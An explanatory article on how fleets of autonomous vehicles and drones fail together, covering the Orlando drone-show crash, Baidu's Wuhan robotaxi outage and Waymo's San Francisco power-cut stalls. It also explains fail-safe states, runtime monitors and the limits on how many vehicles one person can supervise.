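Blocking replacements cannot help when every vehicle is already flying with the same mistake. This happened at a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, where the company Sky Elements had set up 500 drones weighing about a kilogram each. Some of them collided and fell shortly after take-off. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). Searchers recovered about 43 fallen drones, and five more probably sank in the lake, so the show lost about a tenth of its aircraft.

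The drones followed flight paths from a central system, so a few wrong settings could affect hundreds of healthy aircraft. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), which reports the investigators' final findings, describes four errors:

| Setting | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the show | About 5 metres from the intended spot | The system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths |
| Heading | Rotated by about 7 degrees | The show moved about 18 metres closer to the spectators |
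| Correction of the centre | Reached only 498 of the 500 drones | Two drones had different positions |
| Geofence buffer | 5 metres, when the company's standard was 1 metre | The safety area shrank |

A seven-degree rotation moves a point 150 metres from the centre of rotation by about 18 metres. The rotation also brought the geofence, which should have contained a stray drone, too close to the audience. The buffer was wrong because Sky Elements had changed its standard 12 days earlier and the pilot had not updated his laptop.

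The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how the crew confirmed that the software matched on all the show computers. About five drones would not accept the launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and, with about five minutes to go, rebooted the whole fleet. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two. The green status meant that a drone was working, but not that its flight plan matched where it was standing. The preliminary report adds that the crew had not sent the launch file containing the final flight paths.

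The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for anyone else to verify such settings. That finding seems more useful to other operators, because people will sometimes enter a wrong number, particularly five minutes before a show. Software could have caught this error by comparing the drones' satellite positions on the ground with their planned starting points, and could have blocked them from arming if hundreds were about five metres out.

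The pilot had few good options after take-off. The first visible sign of trouble was the layers of drones rising unevenly. The collisions happened as the drones moved into position for the first picture. Pausing the show would have taken several steps, and he would then have had to recover hundreds of drones from mid-air. He judged it safer to let the show continue while he watched the remaining drones and their data. Those drones finished the show and landed without further incident.

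That outcome is consistent with his judgment but doesn't prove it right, because the show continued closer to the crowd than planned. The best time to intervene was probably at the uneven take-off, when each drone was still close to its launch spot. A single command to land straight down might have worked then, if Sky Elements had prepared and rehearsed one.

Sky Elements has since allowed more setup time, expanded its pilot training and required a chief pilot or second-in-command to verify the show before launch. This second check will be independent only if that person also measures where the drones are standing, because someone who just reads the settings off the pilot's laptop could approve the same wrong centre.

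## Fail-safe design: what a vehicle does when something fails

The pilot of the Orlando show had no rehearsed command ready when his drones began to rise unevenly. Fail-safe design means choosing a response in advance and building it into the vehicle, so it works even when nobody is watching. The designer first chooses a safe state, which depends on where the vehicle is when the fault occurs.

### Choosing a safe state

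The table compares seven responses for cars, ships and two kinds of drone. A multirotor has several propellers that let it hover, whereas a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving forwards to stay in the air.

| Response | Vehicles that can use it | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Cars; ships, after some distance | In a fast lane, in a tunnel or outside a fire station |
| Pull over | Cars; ships can leave a shipping lane | Where there is no hard shoulder, or with faulty sensors on that side |
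| Land at once | Multirotors; fixed-wing drones need a clear strip, a net or a parachute | Over water, traffic or a crowd |
| Hover | Multirotors; fixed-wing drones have to circle instead | With a low battery or an unreliable position |
| Return home | Drones; cars and ships if they can still steer | With too little energy, or when many vehicles do it at once |
| Drift | Ships | Near a coast or other traffic |
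| Continue the job | All of them | If the fault affects steering, braking or sensing |

The time available after a failure also varies widely. If a ship loses power ten nautical miles from a coast and the current carries it towards the shore at one knot, its operator has ten hours to restart it or send a tug. A multirotor that flies for 30 minutes on a full battery can hover for about six minutes on the last 20%. A car that stops in a fast lane is in danger immediately. A driver approaching at 80 kilometres an hour travels about 33 metres in the 1.5 seconds before braking and another 41 metres while braking hard, so the driver has to notice the stopped car from about 75 metres away.

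When a fault affects only the vehicle's job, continuing is often the best response. For example, a survey ship with a broken sonar is safer staying on its planned route than stopping in a shipping lane.

Road-vehicle engineers call a car's safe state a minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre that gets it there a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called this if the vehicle makes it without assessing its surroundings, because stopping may still leave an unacceptable risk. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that driverless cars need to cooperate with people on the scene instead of relying on a passive stop, because stopped cars can obstruct traffic and fire crews.

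A vehicle can also become dangerous after it has stopped. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) examines a driverless vehicle that shields road workers on motorways. In its "Safe Halt" state, the vehicle does not monitor its surroundings. If it failed to stay still, it could drift into the next lane in front of a convoy of trucks. The analysis gives this hazard a high exposure rating because the vehicle uses Safe Halt on every deployment.

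Someone then has to deal with the stopped vehicle. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that regulations require the stopping manoeuvre but don't specify how to resolve the standstill that follows. They suggest a health check, after which the car could rejoin traffic or "limp" to a better place. They expect cars to need outside help with this, at least while such services are new.

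### Stopping safely or keeping enough function

A fail-safe system stops safely when something breaks. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so they come on if a hose bursts. A fail-operational system keeps working well enough to reach safety. Aircraft need some of this because they have to keep flying until they can land. A drone with eight motors can usually fly normally after losing one, but a drone with four usually cannot. A car that has to pull over after its computer fails needs a second computer, as well as working power, steering and brakes.

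The longer a vehicle needs its backup, the more reliable that backup has to be. Suppose a backup fails once every 1,000 hours on average. A car that needs three minutes to reach the next exit has a 0.005% chance of losing its backup on the way, while a ship five days from port has an 11% chance.

These figures assume that the backup was working when the main system failed. If the backup is always switched on and the software tests it only once a day, a fault stays hidden for 12 hours on average. The chance that the car's backup has already failed is then about 1.2%, or 240 times the chance that it fails during the three-minute drive. Testing the backup before every trip would probably improve safety more than buying a better one.

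### When the link drops

A drone that loses its link can usually still fly, but nobody can warn or redirect it. A designer therefore stores a sequence of responses on board. An inspection drone might use these illustrative timers:

| Time since the last message | Response |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | Carry on, because short dropouts are common |
| 2 seconds | Declare a lost link, hover and try the second radio |
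| 30 seconds | Climb to the return height and fly home by a stored route |
| On arrival | Wait up to 60 seconds for the dock to confirm that its lid is open, then go to the alternate landing site |
| At any point | Land at the nearest stored site if the battery no longer covers the flight home |

If the link returns, the drone should report its position but wait for confirmation before resuming the job. Otherwise an unreliable link could make it turn back and forth until its battery ran low.

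The designer has to balance wasted flights against time out of contact. Suppose one flight in ten has a dropout longer than two seconds, but only one in 500 has a dropout longer than 30. A fleet that makes 500 flights a day would abandon 50 if its drones turned for home after two seconds, and one if they waited for 30. But a drone that kept flying at 15 metres per second for those 30 seconds would cover 450 metres with nobody able to redirect it. Hovering avoids this but uses some battery charge.

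### When the whole fleet returns

If a central server fails, every drone's timer starts at the same moment. The fleet of 40 drones from the charging example has about 16 in the air at any time. Without the dispatcher to space them out, all 16 would head for the same site at the same height. Any of the 120 possible pairs could collide, and the drones would get closer together as they neared the site.

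Giving each drone its own return height helps prevent collisions. At intervals of five metres, 16 drones need a stack 75 metres tall. They still have to cross one another's heights as they climb and descend, and an error of a few metres in measured height could eliminate the gap between two drones.

Drones also use energy while they wait to land. If all 16 arrive together and land one at a time, taking 45 seconds each, the last drone waits more than 11 minutes. In the worst case, they arrive with only their 20% reserve, which lasts six minutes, so only eight land before the batteries run out. This can happen even if every drone has obeyed the reserve rule. Operators can avoid it by storing a different landing time or site in each drone, much like the fail-safe return schedule from Panagou's group.

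Landing immediately avoids the queue, but the drones may not be above suitable ground. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After what TII calls a technical glitch, as many as 440 attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River, and the operator lost almost 350 in the water. Nobody was hurt. Landing in the river may have been safest for a crowd on the bank, but water is a poor landing site for a fleet meant to fly again.

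### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, began stopping in traffic across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). AP (2026) reported that some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

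Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the usual figure of at least 100 affected cars to a traffic officer in a video. A later Chinese article, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at about 80 to 100. Estimates of the whole Wuhan fleet range from more than 500 cars to more than 1,000, so most of the fleet may have been unaffected, but nobody has published how many cars were on the road that evening.

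City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while large trucks sped past. Emergency calls made through the car repeatedly disconnected. He reached a hotline by phone, waited almost an hour for a specialist who never came, and then called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at around 11 p.m. and escorted him off the elevated road. Another passenger, Zhou, waited an hour and a half on an elevated road before passing traffic police rescued her. She said Apollo Go still charged her the full fare.

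The doors could be opened from inside, so riders on quieter streets got out. On the ring road, many reasonably judged that staying in the car was safer than getting out into traffic. Staying inside was also dangerous. Dashcam footage appears to show a driver hitting a stopped Apollo Go car from behind on a busy multi-lane road, according to TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

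### What caused the outage

Police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding on the cause and said the investigation was continuing. Baidu made no public statement about the cause in the days that followed. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. A customer-service agent told another rider much the same. These may have been stock phrases not based on any diagnosis.

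Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central systems than a failure of the driving software. 数智研究社 states as fact that losing the cloud connection triggered a minimal risk stop, but names no source.

Judging by the riders' accounts, a fault in Baidu's own systems is more likely than a failure of the city's mobile network, because people could still phone the hotline and the police. One rider reached an agent through the car's SOS button within seconds, so at least that car still had some connection. Another said her car stopped four or five times before it stopped for good. An intermittent link, an overloaded server or a faulty software update could explain this.

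On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings, but no official explanation seems to have followed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. By then Apollo Go had resumed service in outlying parts of Wuhan, after China ended a permit suspension that followed the outage (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In August the service updated its user agreement, which lists network faults and lost communications among the risks that riders accept when they order a car.

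### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

If a single car loses its connection and stops, other traffic can usually get round it while a crew drives out. Suppose a crew needs 30 minutes to reach and clear each car. With 100 stopped cars and 20 crews, the average wait is an hour and a half, and the last cars wait two and a half hours. The cars spend a total of 150 hours standing in traffic, compared with half an hour for the single car, so 100 times as many cars create 300 times as much exposure to a collision. This calculation leaves out the traffic jams, which would slow the crews and lengthen the waits.

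Central services also tend to become overloaded when the cars most depend on them. A Wuhan rider took 30 minutes to reach customer service. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars could still contact their remote staff, but they sent more requests for confirmation at dead traffic lights than the team could handle. Dozens of cars stopped, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

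A better design would match the response to the service that has failed. A car that loses contact with its dispatcher could finish its trip and accept no more. A car that loses remote assistance could leave the ring road and park at a place stored in its own map. A car would stop in a live lane only if it could no longer steer or detect traffic.

A car that loses its link can reasonably stop soon afterwards, since the operator can no longer recall or help it, but parking at the roadside achieves almost the same thing as stopping in traffic. Zhu also thought the cars should have pulled over. Lu told Wang that his car did leave the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. If Lu is right, the car could still drive, and it stopped in traffic because the system was designed to do so, not because it was physically unable to continue.

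China's first mandatory standard for automated cars takes effect in July 2027. A draft of the standard required highly automated cars to manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

Pulling over could still fail if a hundred cars chose the same lay-by. Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues (2021) warn in *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* that emergency stops become riskier when several vehicles stop in the same area at about the same time. In their prototype, roadside equipment tells cars where they can stop safely and spreads out the places where they hand control back to a driver. Driverless taxis could use the same advice about stopping places, although they have no driver to take over. A direct radio link to roadside equipment might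 keep working when a company's servers fail, but it could fail too, so each car would still need its own list of stopping places.

### How a runtime monitor works

A car can detect a lost link more easily than it can detect that its driving software is still running but about to do something dangerous. Engineers cannot test complex software in every situation, particularly if it includes a neural network. A runtime monitor lets them rely on a much smaller program to prevent the worst outcomes.

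The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article on using simplicity to control complexity. In a drone, it works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as flying on towards a building at 15 metres per second.
2. The monitor measures the drone's position and speed, preferably with separate sensors, and predicts where the drone would be at the next check if it followed the command.
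3. The switching condition tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the drone safe from that point. If so, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, a switch disconnects the complex controller, and the fallback controller carries out a simple action such as braking to a hover.
5. The complex controller regains control only when the drone is well clear of the limit. Without this gap, the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

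The switching condition has to depend on whether the drone can still recover, because a drone one metre inside a boundary may be moving too fast to stop before crossing it. A barrier function, like the one in the reserve rule, can express this condition.

The standards body ASTM International published the approach as an aircraft standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard also covers checks on the data the monitor receives and allows more than one fallback controller. A developer can treat the complex software as untrusted but has to show that the monitor, the switch and the fallback are reliable enough for the hazard. This saves a great deal of work if those parts are simple.

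### A geofence example

A geofence monitor has to switch early enough for the drone to stop before the boundary. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed towards the boundary, $t_r$ the total reaction time, $a$ the braking deceleration and $e$ the largest expected position error. Suppose the sensors, monitor and motors together take 0.5 seconds to react, the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and its estimated position may be wrong by up to 3 metres.

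| Speed over the ground (m/s) | Distance covered while reacting (m) | Braking distance (m) | Switching distance with position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 24.7 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 48 |
| 20 | 10 | 66.7 | 79.7 |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second more than triples the distance. A fixed switching line 48 metres inside the boundary would leave enough room at 15 metres per second in still air. A tailwind of 5 metres per second would raise the same drone's ground speed to 20 metres per second, and it could overshoot the boundary by 32 metres. The monitor should therefore use the measured ground speed to recalculate the distance.

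The margin also uses up space. At 15 metres per second, it leaves only a four-metre-wide strip of a 100-metre-wide site where the drone can fly towards either edge without triggering the monitor. The mission software has to slow the drone near the boundary, or the fallback will constantly interrupt the job.

Some geofences cut the motors instead of braking, which protects the airspace beyond the fence but not necessarily the ground. The British show drone whose motors cut out at 196 metres would have taken at least 6.3 seconds to fall. A drone moving sideways at 8 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time. Such a geofence needs a buffer wide enough to cover the sideways distance a drone travels as it falls, including any drift from wind.

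### Where a monitor fails

A monitor depends on accurate sensors. One that used the same laser sensors as the Amazon drones in Oregon would have made the same mistake in the rain. It helps to give the monitor separate sensors, ideally of a different type.

The monitor can also act too late. At 15 metres per second, an extra second of delay adds 15 metres to the stopping distance. A delay could occur if the monitor shares a computer with the complex software and has to wait for processing time, so a designer may give it its own processor. Switching much earlier avoids the problem but interrupts more flights that would have ended safely.

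Two fallbacks that work separately can cause a collision when combined. If two drones meet head-on and each is programmed to climb, they may hit each other higher up. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems prevent this by exchanging messages so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Fallbacks can also conflict within a single drone. Its battery monitor may trigger an immediate landing while its geofence monitor requires it to fly back inside the boundary first, so the designer has to decide in advance which takes priority.

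Engineers cannot test every such combination in a large fleet. If each of 40 drones is either flying normally or using its fallback, there are about a trillion combinations, even ignoring the drones' positions. TII likewise warns that the complexity of monitoring grows exponentially with fleet size.

In some situations, a vehicle has no good fallback. A car with failed steering on an elevated road cannot pull over, and a drone with a failing motor above a wide river may have nowhere to land. The only remedy is to keep vehicles out of places from which they could not reach safety. An operator might allow cars on a ring road only if they can reach the next exit without a connection, and plan drone routes so that a landing site is always within reach. This makes some journeys longer and rules out others.

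### Monitors for whole fleets

TII proposes extending runtime monitors to fleets by combining them with checks on the data that vehicles send one another, an approach it calls secure runtime assurance. It lists related projects, including work by GE on collision avoidance for small drones and by the US Air Force Research Laboratory on systems that use AI, but gives no test results for them. The proposal depends on communication between vehicles, which TII acknowledges can be unstable, so each vehicle would still need a monitor that works on its own.

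The gatekeeper method from Panagou's group is a more specific fleet-level version. It directly addresses competition for a charger, but not two robots whose emergency manoeuvres cross.

Monitors for single aircraft have a much stronger record. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used software in its F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The software has only one hazard to prevent, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A fleet operator would need to cut the central link to many vehicles at once on a closed site and count how many reach a safe place. Testing the vehicles one at a time cannot show whether they would run out of places to stop.

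## How many vehicles one person can supervise

A vehicle that has stopped safely often needs a person to get it moving again, and a fleet has far fewer people than vehicles. Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of vehicles one person can supervise. The usual estimate of fan-out works reasonably well when vehicles need help at unrelated times, but it fails when one event makes hundreds of them request help at the same time, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025.

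### The fan-out estimate

Suppose a drone runs unattended for nine minutes and then needs a person for one minute. While it runs, the person can help nine other drones, so one person can look after ten. In general,

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Here $N$ is the number of vehicles per person, $NT$ is the time a vehicle runs unattended and $IT$ is the time each intervention takes. The "plus one" is the vehicle the person is helping.

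*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) credits Olsen and Wood with the idea that there is a limit to how many robots one person can usefully control. In their study, volunteers sent simulated robots on a search, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood expected this plateau to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper found no plateau in some tasks.

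The estimate also depends on how unattended time is defined. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) found several definitions in use, including the time without intervention and the time until performance falls below expectation. A drone might fly for an hour without intervention but perform as expected for only the first ten minutes. If each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) would be 61 by the first definition and 11 by the second.

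### Correcting for waiting

The formula assumes that no two vehicles need help at the same time. If running times and intervention times vary at random, several of the ten drones will sometimes need help at once. By standard queueing theory, a drone then waits an average of two minutes for a one-minute intervention, and two or three drones are out of action on average.

A waiting drone needs attention just as much as one that is getting it, so the correction adds the average wait, $W$, to the intervention time:

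$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + W} + 1$$

The result is the fleet size at which, on average, one vehicle is waiting or getting help. Because the wait depends on the number of vehicles, an engineer has to solve for both together. In this example, the fleet size drops from ten drones to about six, and each waits about 43 seconds.

The time a person needs to understand each new situation also adds to $IT$, because no other drone gets help in the meantime. If that takes 30 seconds, the simple estimate for the same drones falls from ten to seven. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of how one operator handles several cars at road works, treats these switching delays as an open problem. It also repeats a question from earlier work about how many extra people the other $N - 1$ vehicles need if one of a person's $N$ vehicles needs a full takeover.

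One option is to divide the work among several people. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) has a fleet manager oversee the fleet, a remote operator help one vehicle at a time, and a field operator go to vehicles that neither of them can help. It cites an argument that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time.

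### What pilots notice as a fleet grows

Experiments with people suggest that as one person supervises more vehicles, awareness falls before output does. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots wore a headset showing a miniature model of five buildings with simulated drones inspecting them. Each pilot ran seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The drones mostly flew themselves, but the pilots launched them after charging, rerouted them and dealt with lost satellite positioning. To test awareness, the researchers froze each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

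| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Awareness of the drones' status, which matters most for safety, had already dropped sharply at ten drones, even though 15 looks best in the last row. The pilots had time to improve the plan with five drones but mostly reacted to alerts with 15. Most of the professionals thought five was realistic for real flights.

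Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely. The site also had only 532 inspection points, so 15 drones were probably running out of work. That, rather than overload, may explain the lower output per drone.

A self-charging fleet also changes size as vehicles leave for the charger and return. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

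Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy but did affect effort. People tended to find a given swarm size harder after watching a slightly larger swarm than after watching one of the same size, and no harder or even easier after a slightly smaller one. When the number changed by eight, this difference in effort disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

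Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones a few at a time and using larger changes to clear the lingering effort. A dispatcher could easily add drones gradually by spacing out departures. Withdrawing many at once is harder because they would all reach the chargers together. The participants were online volunteers, not trained operators, and in a real fleet software would usually report a missing drone. The experiment therefore measures how well people keep track of many drones, and is weaker evidence of how well they would solve a drone's problem.

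### Trusting the software too much

Neither experiment was designed to measure over-trust, which means accepting what software proposes without checking it properly. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) cites a claim that trust strongly affects how much attention a robot takes up. An operator who trusts a robot too much will leave it alone for longer, which raises the measured $NT$ and the fan-out. This can make the operator seem more efficient, but it doesn't make the robot safer.

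Rare errors are easy to approve by mistake. An assistant who answers one request a minute for eight hours handles 480. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the assistant will see one about every two shifts and approve nearly everything else correctly. A fleet operator could measure how often assistants miss errors by adding simulated requests with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

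Software can also rely too heavily on human input. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a case investigated by the NTSB in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo says its cars can reject bad suggestions, but this one did not, so its software did not provide an independent check on the assistant.

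### Why averages mislead

A hypothetical fleet of 800 vehicles has ten remote assistants, who answer the vehicles' requests for guidance without driving them. Each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the team can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, each vehicle sends a request every two hours, so the assistants receive fewer than seven a minute and are busy a third of the time. If the requests arrive at random, only about one in 400 has to wait.

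Now suppose a change across the whole city makes each vehicle request help again 15 minutes after every answer. The team still gives 20 answers a minute, and each answer keeps a vehicle running for 15 minutes, so 300 vehicles are running at any time. Another 10 are getting an answer, and the other 490 are waiting, each for about 25 minutes.

| Time from an answer to the next request | Vehicles waiting | Average wait |
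|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Almost none | Well under a second |
| 1 hour | Fewer than one | 1 to 2 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 190 | 9.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 490 | 24.5 minutes |

Doubling the normal number of requests makes no noticeable difference, but quadrupling it stops nearly a quarter of the fleet. At about 40 minutes between requests, the assistants have no spare time left. If requests are more frequent than that, the queue grows until so many vehicles are standing still that the rest send requests no faster than the team can answer them.

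The operator would have little time to react. If the vehicles started requesting assistance at random times, about 300 would be waiting after 15 minutes. After conditions returned to normal, the team would need about half an hour to clear a full queue. Yet in the records for a day with one such hour, the assistants would appear busy less than 40% of the time.

A national estimate has the same weakness. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's calculation that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But the paper estimates that an emergency could produce 147,000 requests at once, nearly eight for each operator. At five minutes per request, the last cars would wait more than half an hour even if every operator were free.

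Pooling assistants helps with ordinary variation in demand. If each of the ten assistants had 80 vehicles of their own, a third of requests would arrive while that assistant was busy, and the average wait would be about 15 seconds. A shared team nearly always has someone free. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) also compares separate teams for three counties with one team for all of them. But with a shared team, a crisis in one city can delay answers in every other city, unless the operator reserves some assistants for those cities.

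### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer, which puts a human in the loop at that junction. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published soon after the power cut, Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and it had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

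The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. The table combines that account with Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are already out, and the cars cope |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
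| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

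The power cut was a common-cause failure because it disabled traffic lights and Waymo's depots at the same time. Suspending the service stopped new rides, but cars already on the street still had to park or drive back through junctions where the lights were out.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, 62 in all according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo knew of two cars that firefighters, police or other emergency workers had moved, while the city's records contain at least four. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, so they averaged about two stops each, though some accounts, including KQED's, reported more than 1,500 stalled cars.

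The city identified 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were too busy to record every incident. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

People who tried to report the stopped cars also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. The mayor eventually texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car that was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

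### Why the queue formed

Waymo objects that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic. It says some had other causes, such as congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary waits behind other vehicles, and that only an expert review could establish whether a car needed help. The objection is fair, but Waymo did not include the same count for a normal Saturday, which would help to separate the power cut's effect from everyday stops. It also treats the length and location of the stops as confidential, so the city cannot tell a two-minute pause in a side street from an hour in a junction.

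The amount of work alone doesn't explain the delays. Answering one request for every stop, at 30 seconds each, would take about 13 hours of work. Waymo says it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, who could finish that in 11 minutes if all were available. Even a request at each of the 7,000 dark traffic lights Waymo says its cars crossed would keep them busy for only 50 minutes.

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests it received or how long each took, and the same assistants serve other cities. Still, these figures suggest that the timing and handling of requests mattered at least as much as the total. Waymo sends each request to an assistant certified for that type of task, so some assistants may have been free but unable to help.

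Soon after the event, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested another explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and that these can cause spiralling delays beyond those from a shortage of staff. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. If ten cars stand in a line, answering the last car's request first achieves nothing. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that ranks vehicles by how likely they are to need an operator, but in a jam the ranking would also have to account for which car is blocking the others.

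Engineers grade driving automation by level, and a level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for an assistant qualifies as level 4. He says a car that just stops where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, meaning it still relies on a person as its backup.

### Waymo's fixes

By late January Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area where the power is out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking areas is probably more valuable because it prevents requests instead of speeding up the answers. In the hypothetical fleet, doubling the time between requests from 15 to 30 minutes would cut the number of waiting vehicles by 300. Doubling the number of assistants from 10 to 20 would cut it by 310, but the operator would have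 to find ten more trained people within minutes.

Both changes address only dark traffic lights, whereas an alert for any unusual rise in requests would also cover a flood or an earthquake. Waymo told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents and set up a way to prioritise problems. However, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March hearing, records that the company would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

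City officials asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint exercises to test them. They also wanted Waymo's software to follow the fire department's "avoid the area" messages automatically, which the company did not promise at the hearing. One city supervisor objected to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. Distance was probably a minor factor that night. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the United States, and the extra 100 milliseconds hardly matters when a car has been waiting for minutes.

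The fixes did not address the loss of charge that stranded cars in the July 2026 fireworks jam, or the lost connection that probably stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

### What companies disclose about staffing

Waymo was the only one of seven American companies to tell Senator Markey how many assistants it has on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number at about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. Some of those vehicles are always charging or parked, so the ratio for cars on the road is lower. The company treats its exact ratio as confidential.

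The same source gives 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an assistant is on duty. If each ride produced one 30-second request, each assistant would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. That leaves plenty of spare time on an average day, but the invented fleet's staffing did too. The figures also date from February, when Waymo served six cities. By August it was sending cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

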